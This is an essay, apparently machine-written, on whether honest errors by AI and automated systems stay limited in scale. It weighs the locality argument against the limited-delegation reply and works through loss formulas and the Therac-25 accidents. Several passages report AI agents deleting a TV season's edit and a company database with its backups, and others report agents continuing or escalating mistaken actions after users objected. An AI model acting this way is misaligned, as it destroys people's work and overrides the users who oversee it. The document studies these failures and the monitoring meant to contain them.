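# Software and automation disasters as evidence of how large AI errors can grow

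## The argument that honest errors stay local

Software and automation disasters are accidents in which a computer program or automatic control system causes serious unintended harm, such as radiation overdoses, airliner crashes, sudden trading losses, regional blackouts and false accusations of benefit fraud. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) care about these accidents because they bear on a dispute over how much harm an AI system with no bad aim could cause by mistake. Some hold that such mistakes stay limited in scale, and that a catastrophe would require either deliberate misuse or a system with harmful goals of its own. Critics reply that past mistakes stayed small because people had put machines in charge of very little.

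In a relatively small case from October 2026, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) reportedly deleted the entire final cut of an upcoming season of a Swedish reality competition show, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. The agent had access to the production server, and months of work were lost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Apparently nobody wanted the footage deleted, and the loss was limited to one production. The damage may have stayed local because mistakes usually do, or because the agent could reach only a television edit.

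Researchers can also provoke such accidents on purpose. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) reports tests in which agents trained to be helpful run into ordinary errors in their computing environment. The agents shift from dependable work towards aimless trial and error, some of it harmful, even though no attacker is involved.

### Honest error, misuse and misalignment

An honest error is a failure that causes harm no person or system was aiming at, such as the deleted television season. Misuse is different because a person wants the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to do harm against the developer's intent, as when the system helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure.

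Misalignment has no agreed definition. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and misaligned if it is not. By that definition, an aligned assistant can still misread an instruction or overlook a side effect. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, limits misalignment to unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society.

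Shah and colleagues call harm misalignment when the system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know it was causing harm. They use "know" very broadly, so harm counts as misalignment if its cause lies inside the system or its training, and as a mistake if the cause lies in surroundings the system could not see. Their example of a mistake is a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who is at a funeral and has not said so.

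Shah and colleagues classify a loan-scoring system as misaligned if a bias inside the model makes it reject too many applicants from minority groups, even if nobody intended the harm. They also require a mistake to consist of a short sequence of outputs, and they put harm that builds up slowly in a separate category, structural risk. Their judgement that mistakes rarely cause severe harm therefore leaves out biased systems and probably most faults that run for years, although both are honest errors in the ordinary sense.

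Some failures start with a person's honest error but are goal-directed, meaning that the system competently pursues an aim its designers did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes an example from the training of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign on the reward, the score that training pushes upwards. The model kept writing fluent text but became as offensive as it could. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. Evidence about ordinary bugs may not apply to systems like that.

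In forecasting, a reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. Shah and colleagues use other heavily researched technologies as a reference class to judge whether AI capabilities will leap ahead suddenly. They look at how often those technologies did so and conclude that such leaps are rare, but add that the estimate may fail if the way people build AI changes enough. Predictions about the size of future AI errors that rely on old software failures could fail for the same reason.

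### What counts as a catastrophe

A radiation overdose and a trading loss have no common unit, so comparing them takes at least three measures: deaths, money lost, and the number of people seriously affected. Writers on AI risk set different thresholds for the most severe harms.

| Term | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Particular people or communities, up to hundreds of thousands of people | Grey and Segerie |
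| High-impact | More than $1 trillion of damage in total, in 2021 dollars | Carlsmith |
| Severe harm | Enough to "significantly harm humanity", with no figure | Shah and colleagues |
| Catastrophic | About 10% of the world's population, with recovery possible | Grey and Segerie |
| Existential | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Carlsmith |

"Catastrophe" is most useful in Grey and Segerie's sense, which today means serious harm to some 800 million people. Their historical comparisons are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The harm must be serious because a short power cut can affect tens of millions of people but ruin few lives. Carlsmith's trillion dollars gives a lower threshold for losses measured mainly in money. These levels of harm need separate arguments, since proving that honest errors will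 never end civilisation would not settle whether one could kill a million people.

### The case for locality

The locality argument is that honest errors do bounded damage because the failing system has limited power and does not resist correction, so people notice the failure and stop it.

Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, gave an early version of this argument in an online discussion of a 2018 essay in which Christiano defined alignment. Shah divided the work of building safe AI into motivation (getting a system to try to do what people want) and competence (making it good enough to succeed). He granted that a well-motivated system could blunder, but he thought its blunders were much less likely to cause something like human extinction and would probably lead to small problems. He allowed an exception for a well-meaning system that builds a misaligned successor.

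That was an intuition about likelihoods, and Carlsmith supplies reasons for it. He starts from the contrast between an ordinary technological accident and a loss of control over an intelligent agent. When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, the damage is what he calls passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but it is not trying to spread. Pathogens and computer viruses come closer, and even they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. A power-seeking AI system would be working against the people who wanted to contain it. About systems that do not seek power, Carlsmith makes three claims:

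- The power such a system already has limits the harm it can do.
- The system will not try to keep that power when people move to stop it.
- It is therefore much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

The argument depends most on its claim that people and institutions will notice and contain errors, which is an empirical question. The claim that the system will not resist is true by hypothesis, since Carlsmith is describing systems that do not seek power, but it leaves open how quickly anyone would step in. The system's existing power does limit the harm, but that limit can be high or low. The claim holds for a program that runs a national grid as well as for one that tidies a video archive. Others might also use Carlsmith's conclusion to support more than it claims. He accepts that systems without any drive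 for power "may cause a lot of harm" but doubts that the harm would reach the existential row of the table.

Shah and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. Their standard example is an AI agent that runs a power grid. Unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, the agent overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. They give two reasons why such errors should rarely grow into severe harm. Where people expect attackers, they build defences against sabotage, which should also stop accidents. Where accidents are the main worry, as in industrial plants, safety engineering already guards against them. Shah and colleagues believe that testing and similar practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they concede that this partly reflects the high bar for severe harm. They conclude that severe harm is significantly less likely to come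 from AI mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, and they set mistakes aside for the rest of the paper.

The point about attackers is weaker than it looks, because many defences keep outsiders out and an agent at work is already inside. The Swedish production could have had excellent protection against hackers and still lost its season. To guard against misalignment, Shah and colleagues recommend that developers treat an AI system as an untrusted insider by monitoring it and restricting its access. That would also help against mistakes, wherever companies do it. The point about safety engineering, as they acknowledge, depends on people continuing to apply such precautions to AI.

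They also list reasons for worry. Mistakes can do significantly more harm as systems become more agentic, because more of their outputs act on the world directly. An agent may lack context that any human colleague would have. For example, doctors and nurses pass on much key information by word of mouth, and a system that reads only the digital records will miss it. When a system splits a large job into nested parts, the component handling one part may lack information about the constraints on the whole.

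Shah and colleagues name two settings where a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm. The first is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition could push states to deploy AI despite the risk. The second is research, where an AI system might invent something destructive without realising it. They give the example of "mirror life", a technology whose dangers scientists happen to have flagged in advance. Grey and Segerie describe a precedent that didn't involve AI, in which the people who introduced chlorofluorocarbons for use in refrigerants and fire extinguishers unknowingly opened a hole in the ozone layer that threatened all life on Earth. Carlsmith's limit gives little protection in such a case, because the inventors didn't need great power over the atmosphere for widespread use of their product to damage it.

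Other developers list mistakes among the dangers without ranking them. In its guidance for its Claude models, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic names mistakes by AI models, along with misuse and harmful values, as routes to large-scale catastrophe. It also asks that humans keep enough oversight to limit the impact of errors and correct course. On this view, people have to keep up the work of noticing and containing errors, and that work could lapse.

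### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and long-standing contributions to AI safety, answered Shah in the same online discussion. He liked the division into motivation and competence but rejected the suggestion that the urgent problems are all problems of motivation. Dai thought it crucial to help people understand their own values and to defend those values against manipulation by other AI systems, and both tasks are partly matters of competence.

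In Dai's examples, which are very different from a burnt-out power line, well-meaning AI systems might give people new powers faster than their moral judgement could adapt. They might offer pleasures like stronger versions of today's video games and social media. They might also respond to an ethical question with a sincere argument that is wrong and extremely persuasive. If Dai is right, such errors undermine the most important part of the locality argument, because they damage the judgement of the people who ought to notice them.

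Shah replied that a well-motivated system should easily see that it ought to help people work out their values, and ought to avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai asked how the system could tell which actions were high-impact before it knew what people valued. With enough uncertainty about values, almost any action might qualify. Shah was less hopeful about defending people against manipulation, which he thought a more distant problem, and he said he would support using the division without the label of urgency. Neither persuaded the other on how likely such errors are, and the exchange is not evidence that they will happen. It does show that the locality argument works best for failures that are easy to notice.

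Dai returns to this theme in Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, where he discusses whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. His list of neglected problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the need for such competence in AI-assisted safety research. This relates to the exception Shah had allowed, that a system helping with safety research could make an innocent mistake and approve a misaligned successor. Past disasters provide little evidence about such mistakes, since investigators can only report errors that somebody noticed.

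### The limited-delegation reply

A simpler objection, the limited-delegation reply, is that past damage was bounded only because people had given machines little power over high stakes. Delegation here means letting a machine's output take effect without a person approving each action. The objection applies even if the errors are ordinary ones. People who make this reply can accept every fact about the old accidents and still dispute why the damage was bounded.

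The flipped sign at OpenAI is consistent with both the argument that honest errors stay local and the reply to it. The model did not resist, and the researchers discovered the fault as soon as they looked, which fits the argument for locality. But the model could only produce text in a training run. A system with the same fault and control over something valuable would have had all night to act.

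Shah and colleagues come close to conceding the reply in their own advice. One of their remedies for mistakes is to keep AI out of extreme-stakes situations altogether. They think this is feasible because there are few settings in which a handful of innocent actions could cause severe harm, and they cite the fact that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also propose "shields", separate systems that check each action before it takes effect, and gradual deployment from low stakes to high. These measures are sensible, but if safety from mistakes depends on withholding power from machines, a good record under that policy cannot show what would happen without it.

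If the locality argument is right, individual mistakes will do more harm as machines gain power, but people will go on catching them, and the largest losses will stay far below a catastrophe. If the limited-delegation reply is right, the largest losses will grow as people give machines higher-stakes tasks. Much would then depend on what the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it.

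A forecast by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) makes the disagreement more important. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, they expect capable systems on hard tasks to fail more often by behaving erratically, in ways that resemble industrial accidents, than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. They add that the risks from failure become more severe as people entrust AI with more consequential tasks.

In the grid agent example, the locality view holds that engineers see the burnt-out line, restore the supply and correct the maintenance records, and that this remains roughly true however much of the grid the agent runs. On the limited-delegation view, the result depends on how many lines the agent controls, how many of them share the same gap in the records, and how long the agent acts before an engineer can overrule it.

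## What determines how much damage an error does

Quantities like those in the grid example set the size of most losses from automated errors. When a faulty system repeats the same mistake at a steady rate, five of them multiply:

loss = harmful actions per minute × harm per action × number of copies × minutes until someone stops it × share of the harm that nobody can reverse

Suppose a payment program develops a fault and sends 10 wrong payments a minute, each for $500. Staff stop it after 30 minutes, when it has sent 300 payments worth $150,000. They recover 80% of the money, so the loss is $30,000. If 1,000 copies of the program have the same fault and run for the same time, the loss is $30 million.

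A tenfold change in any part changes the total tenfold. Stopping the program after three minutes would save as much as recovering 98% of the money instead of 80%. The locality argument relies heavily on the last two parts, because it assumes that people stop errors quickly and correct them. The limited-delegation reply is mainly about the first three, which grow as people give machines more to do. Both could be right about the parts they cover. Engineers might still stop every fault within 30 minutes while losses grow a thousandfold because a thousand times as many copies are running.

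Carlsmith's claim that a system's existing power limits the harm it can do is also harder to apply when the system has copies. Each payment program has little power, but a shared fault leads all 1,000 to make the same mistake, so the limit becomes their combined power. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, makes this argument about weapons. Thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake, whereas a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical one.

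How long an error lasts depends on the time to detect it and the time to repair it, which Google's reliability engineers estimate separately. Sachto (2022) explains in *Are your SLOs realistic* that going back to the previous version of a program often ends the harm long before anyone has found the cause. If a change is released gradually, engineers can also spot a fault before it reaches every user.

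Errors by AI agents often go undetected. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 152 of 695 cases as undetected failures, and in a quarter of those the agent carried the error into later steps. Detecting an error may not be enough to stop it. In 25 of 42 cases of failed intervention, the agent continued or escalated its mistaken actions after the user objected. These agents may not have been trying to resist, but their errors still had more time to do damage.

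The damage from an error can depend more on the part that nobody can reverse than on the error's total size. In February 2026 the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb accidentally credited customers with 620,000 bitcoins, worth more than $40 billion, in a promotion meant to pay about 2,000 won each. RTHK (2026) reported that Bithumb blocked the 695 affected accounts within 35 minutes and recovered 99.7% of the coins. The exchange had held fewer than 43,000 bitcoins a few months earlier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. Most of the credited coins had never existed, so Bithumb could cancel most of the error in its own books, but it had to cover the 1,788 coins that customers had already sold.

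### Where simple multiplication fails

The product assumes a steady stream of similar actions, but some errors consist of a single action. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, together with its backups. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent did this with one command, which led to a 30-hour outage. No plausible improvement in human reaction time would have helped, but a limit on what the agent could delete or a backup it could not reach would have.

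The parts can also affect one another. The longer the payment program runs, the more time recipients have to spend the money, so a delay increases both the number of payments and the share of the money that can't be recovered. But a fault in 1,000 copies may produce complaints sooner than a fault in one. The payments also stop when the account is empty, even if no one intervenes. Scharre includes the same kind of limit for weapons, which he calls magazine depth, because a weapon cannot fire more ammunition than it carries.

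Errors may also make further errors more likely. If each step of an AI agent's task succeeds independently 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects evidence that the steps are not independent. An older agent built on GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its code edits, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. Difficult tasks probably explain part of that gap, since they cause both the first failure and the second.

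The product underestimates the damage most when one failure triggers others. Suppose the faulty payment program corrupts other programs, so that the number of failing programs doubles every five minutes. After 30 minutes the unrecovered loss is $315,000, against $30,000 for one program alone. After an hour it is about $20 million, against $60,000. Taking twice as long to stop the fault therefore multiplies the loss by 65 instead of two. In a cascade like this, an estimate based on the first failing system will miss nearly all of the damage. Bithumb had a mild cascade when sales of the coins it had credited by mistake pushed down the price of bitcoin for everyone trading on the exchange.

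### Damage potential and human control

Scharre's damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it, combines several of these factors in one measure. It depends on the inherent hazard of the task, the time from failure to correction, and the speed at which the system works. Inherent hazard depends partly on the surroundings, so a self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street.

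How long it takes to correct an error depends on the kind of human control, and Scharre distinguishes three. With a human in the loop, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it continues unless a supervisor intervenes. With a human out of the loop, as in Scharre's example of a thermostat in an empty house, nobody can observe and correct the machine in time, and people find out how it performed only afterwards.

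Applied to the payment program, with 20% of the money unrecovered, the differences are large:

| Human control | Time until correction | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Before the next payment | $100 for each wrong payment a clerk approves |
| On the loop | 30 minutes | $30,000 |
| Out of the loop | The end of a 12-hour run | $720,000 |

Two real anti-radar weapons show the same effect. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours, searching for a radar that no person has chosen. If both mistook civilian objects for radars, the Harpy would have far more time and space in which to find such an object. Each weapon can hit only one target, but Scharre's hypothetical autonomous drone, which carries several missiles, could keep hitting wrong targets until it had fired them all.

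The first row of the table assumes that the clerk checks. In 2003 a US Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile, and the operator, whose approval the system required, authorised the shot that killed the crew. Human checks also failed at Citigroup in April 2024, when the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error before a third noticed it 90 minutes after posting, Fortune (2025) reported. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said in a statement quoted by The Independent that a payment of that size could not have gone through, so another limit contained the error after the approvals failed.

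Scharre expects such failures. He values the human operator mainly as a fail-safe who may not prevent the first mistake but can stop the system from repeating it. Patriot operators regained control after the system shot down the Tornado, and he argues that a fully autonomous version could have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

People can also move from one row to another without anyone deciding they should. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, according to the software company Darwin AI. This suggests that a typical action can be undone, but it is weaker evidence that losses will be small, because the irreversible actions may include the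 most harmful ones.

Supervision on the loop has a different weakness, because the human may react too slowly. Scharre calls a steering wheel in a fast autonomous car "the illusion of control" if the driver isn't paying attention. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that in combat, short decision times and excessive trust in machines lead supervisors to approve the machines' decisions without properly checking them. Even attentive operators may not understand what they see. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open.

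A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) argues against judging autonomous weapons mainly by what an operator can do after switching them on. It recommends that policy define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement, including choices such as where to use a weapon and how much ammunition to give it. These choices reduce the hazard no matter how slowly anyone reacts later. But they help only with dangers that people have foreseen, and the time to correction matters most for dangers that they haven't.

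### A formula for expected loss

Damage potential measures how bad a failure could be, without regard to how often failures happen. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, bring in frequency with a formula for expected loss, the average loss per decision over many decisions:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H given F, A) × E[S given H]

- P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by giving a wrong output.
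- P(H given F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1.
- E[S given H] is the average severity of the harm when harm occurs.

In their example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them. With almost no human review, 85% of failures cause harm, at an average cost of $50,000. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275 per application and $1.275 million a month. If reviewers catch enough failures that only 15% cause harm, the monthly loss falls to $225,000, even though the system still fails on 3% of applications. The inputs are all invented, but the formula is useful for showing that a company can reduce losses without reducing failures.

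The formula is correct if only failures cause harm and the level of automation does not change how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah admit that the second condition may not hold, since a firm that trusts its automation may test it less. They also show that if every failed output causes harm once the system acts on it, the middle term equals the chance that the system acts on a failed output. Engineers can influence that chance directly with approval steps and off switches.

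Srivastava and Sah's formula counts slow detection as part of A, so faster detection reduces the probability of harm. But for an error that repeats rapidly, faster detection mostly reduces severity. Stopping the payment program after five minutes makes the harm smaller but not less likely, because 50 wrong payments have already gone out. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that late detection can increase severity in AI agents, but their calculations hold severity fixed when automation changes.

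Srivastava and Sah's application of their formula to a real disaster is much weaker. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost what they put at $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software update. They set the middle term at 0.9 and the severity at $500 million, then solve for P(F). They conclude that it was about 0.98, "near-certain failure risk" each time the firm deployed software.

That conclusion does not follow, because the left side of the formula is an average over many deployments and $440 million is the result of one. The same method, applied to a single house that burned down, would imply that nearly all houses burn down. The other inputs are also doubtful. The 0.9 is the paper's estimate of Knight's level of automation, reused as a probability of harm, though the credit example pairs an automation level of 0.9 with a probability of 0.85. The $500 million is an estimate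 of the firm's maximum exposure, but the formula requires average severity.

The method calculates a failure probability by dividing each loss by $450 million, so the result depends on the size of the loss and not on how reliable the software was. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight lost over $460 million (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013), which gives a failure probability of 102%, an impossible value. The same order describes an error at Knight ten months earlier, in October 2011, that cost nearly $7.5 million, for which the method gives 1.7%.

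Srivastava and Sah use the 98% to compare remedies, so that comparison is unreliable too. They estimate that better testing would have cut the expected loss by 90% and stronger oversight by 83%. To find the real failure rate, someone would have to count how many updates Knight made and how many went wrong. If one update in 1,000 caused a $460 million loss and the rest caused none, the expected loss would be $460,000 per update. Srivastava and Sah call for such counts, including near misses, elsewhere in the paper.

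Google's engineers include frequency when they estimate how much damage a fault does. Brown's formula in *Know thy enemy* multiplies the time to detect and repair a fault by the number of times it occurs per year and by the share of users affected. A fault that occurs every 100 days, lasts 30 minutes and affects half the users is equivalent to about 55 minutes of complete outage a year. Brown warns that these inputs are often guesses and recommends aiming only for the right order of magnitude.

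The chance of a rare disaster is difficult to estimate. Scharre writes that before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the very low ones. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

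## Therac-25 and the loss of an independent check

A very low estimate of risk also preceded the best-known software accidents in medicine. In 1983 the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) analysed the safety of its new radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at 1 in 100 billion. AECL gave no justification for the number, and its analysis left out programming errors. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result. There was no official investigation, so Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced the story together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

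### Two beams from one machine

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a high-energy beam that could destroy a tumour. For tumours near the surface, it used the electrons directly, at low current, and magnets swept the beam across the treatment area to spread the dose. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened out the beam but absorbed much of it. To get a useful dose through the filter, the machine needed about 100 times the electron current it used for shallow tumours.

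A rotating turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the beam's path. It also had a third position for aiming, where a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would land. If the machine produced the current for X-rays while the target and filter were out of the way, nothing would weaken the beam before it reached the patient.

Machines of this type traditionally had interlocks, separate devices that block a dangerous action whatever the main system commands. AECL and a French company, CGR, had based an earlier model, the Therac-20, on a machine that could run without a computer. The Therac-20 kept that machine's mechanical interlocks and had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to the software and left out some of the hardware safeguards, so the same software set up the beam and checked that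 the setup was safe.

There was still a human in the loop, because an operator had to press a key before each treatment. But the operator sat outside a shielded room and had no independent way to tell whether the beam matched the turntable. AECL had in effect left that check to the software.

### The eight-second race at Tyler

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous tasks acts first. Suppose a cook copies an order from a slip while a waiter is amending it. If the waiter writes first, the customer gets the right meal. If the cook copies first, the slip is correct and the meal is wrong. Tasks in the Therac-25's software shared information in much the same way, with no reliable method of keeping them in step. (A race condition also disabled a control-room alarm system before the 2003 blackout.)

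Two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in March and April 1986. Both times, according to Leveson and Turner, events went as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays where the prescription required "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One task read the entry, chose beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
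3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom.
4. The task adjusting the magnets looked for edits only at the beginning, so it missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
5. Another task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. No part of the program compared the beam settings with the turntable. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

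This was a latent fault, a defect that has no effect until particular conditions trigger it. Slow typing would never have triggered it. The Tyler operator typed fast because she had done the job for some time. After the first accident there, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error.

### The counter at Yakima

The last known accident, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, the program ran a test routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter each time. The program checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so every 256th run returned it to zero and the program skipped the check.

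The operator had moved the turntable to the aiming position and then gave the command to move it back just as the counter reached zero. The program failed to detect that the turntable was still in the aiming position. It turned on the beam at full energy with no target in place and no magnets sweeping it. AECL's simple repair was to have the program set the counter to a fixed nonzero number on every run instead of adding one.

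The table gives Leveson and Turner's figures for all six accidents, in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed. A dash means Leveson and Turner give no figure.

| Date | Place | Prescribed | Estimated actual dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | — | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
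| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | — | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | — | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts, minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 180 | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | — | About 25,000 in AECL's later test | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
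| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 86 | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

Fleischman also counts three deaths from the overdoses. Create Digital, an engineering magazine, reports that four patients died, which is correct only if it includes the Hamilton patient, who died of cancer according to the autopsy. The dose figures are rough estimates, because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different amounts on different machines.

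Nobody has established what caused the first three accidents. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the counter had probably caused the one at Hamilton. In *Fatal Dose*, the journalist Barbara Wade Rose (1994) states as fact that it caused both the Hamilton accident and the first Yakima accident, but Leveson and Turner conclude that the cause cannot be determined.

### The same fault behind an interlock

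The Therac-20 is an unusually good comparison because AECL had reused some of its software routines in the Therac-25. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. He had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using the machine, and that the trouble then disappeared for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in odd ways. Borger found that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses, and he traced the problem to the same bug that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

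Borger could watch the fault occur and the hardware block it. This is more direct evidence for the interlocks than a lower accident rate alone, which could reflect other differences between the two machines. A test at Yakima in 1987 supports the same conclusion. By then AECL had fitted the Therac-25 with a device that measured each pulse of radiation and cut off the beam if a pulse was too strong. Rose reports that the hospital's physicist and an AECL representative tried to cause an accident by disconnecting the other safety mechanisms one by one and reloading the old software, but the new device still shut the machine down.

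The interlocks on the Therac-20 also hid the bug. Blown fuses were only a nuisance, and nobody connected them with the software until people had died elsewhere. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting, so a good record in one machine does not carry over to another. Similarly, any safety record compiled while a separate device was catching the errors may reveal very little about what happens once that device is removed.

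### Why the accidents continued for nineteen months

Each burst of radiation ended within a fraction of a second, too fast for any operator to interrupt, but people could have shortened the 19 months between the first accident and the last.

The machine showed operators a falsely low dose because the beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the sensors meant to measure it. In the first Tyler accident, the screen showed that the patient had received 6 units of the 202 ordered, along with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine defined this as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later said meant a dose either too high or too low. The machine classified the problem as minor, so the operator could continue by pressing one key. She did so while the patient, already burned, was trying to get off the table. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken.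 In Hamilton, where the display read "no dose", the operator tried again four times.

Pressing the key was a reasonable habit. At one clinic, the machine reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and none had involved harm to a patient. One operator testified that she understood from her training that an overdose was virtually impossible.

AECL reinforced that belief. When the physicist at Marietta asked in June 1985 whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, the company replied three days later that it could not. He told Rose that after he raised the matter with colleagues, AECL phoned to warn him that such talk was libel without proof. In February 1986 AECL wrote to Yakima that the Therac-25 could not have caused the first patient's burn. The letter added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although the company had investigated the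 one in Hamilton. The Tyler physicist said that AECL told him the same in March. In its statement to Rose, AECL said that it had reacted quickly and that Leveson and Turner's article contained errors, but it declined to identify them.

AECL mistakenly blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty switch that sensed the turntable's position, though its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Staff at Yakima believed this, so when the first patient injured there developed striped burns, they ruled out the machine and X-rayed the heating pad she slept on to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

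Hospitals also knew little about one another's cases. After the Hamilton accident, AECL warned users to check the turntable but did not mention that a patient had been injured. US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the FDA. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), testimony from the US Congress's audit office, found that only about 25% of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. The FDA seems to have learned of the Marietta accident only after the two in Tyler, ten months later.

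Unlike the earlier hospitals, the one in Tyler could reproduce the fault, because one operator had two accidents within three weeks and remembered exactly what she had typed. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated her edits until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. When AECL still could not reproduce it the next day, Hager explained that the edits had to be typed faster. Four days after the second accident, AECL sent hospitals a letter asking them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and disable the switch with tape. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the danger, and in May 1986 it declared the machine defective.

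Hospitals went on using the Therac-25. Gordon Symonds, a Canadian regulator, told Rose that forbidding its use would have denied patients treatment. AECL and the FDA spent the rest of the year exchanging plans for repairs. In January 1987 the counter fault injured the last patient, and an AECL manager said that changes planned after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed, would have prevented it. In February, the FDA and Canadian authorities had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using the machines for routine treatment until AECL had corrected them.

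In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator requested one that November. AECL did not install one until 1987. Such a device would probably have stopped the last Yakima overdose, when the turntable was in the wrong place. It might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable had moved correctly but the beam settings were wrong. The pulse monitor protected against both faults because it measured the radiation itself.

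### What limited the toll

Only eleven Therac-25s were in use, five in the United States and six in Canada, and each could treat one patient at a time. An overdose on one machine could not cause an overdose on another. These accidents fit well with Carlsmith's claim that a system's existing power limits the harm it can do.

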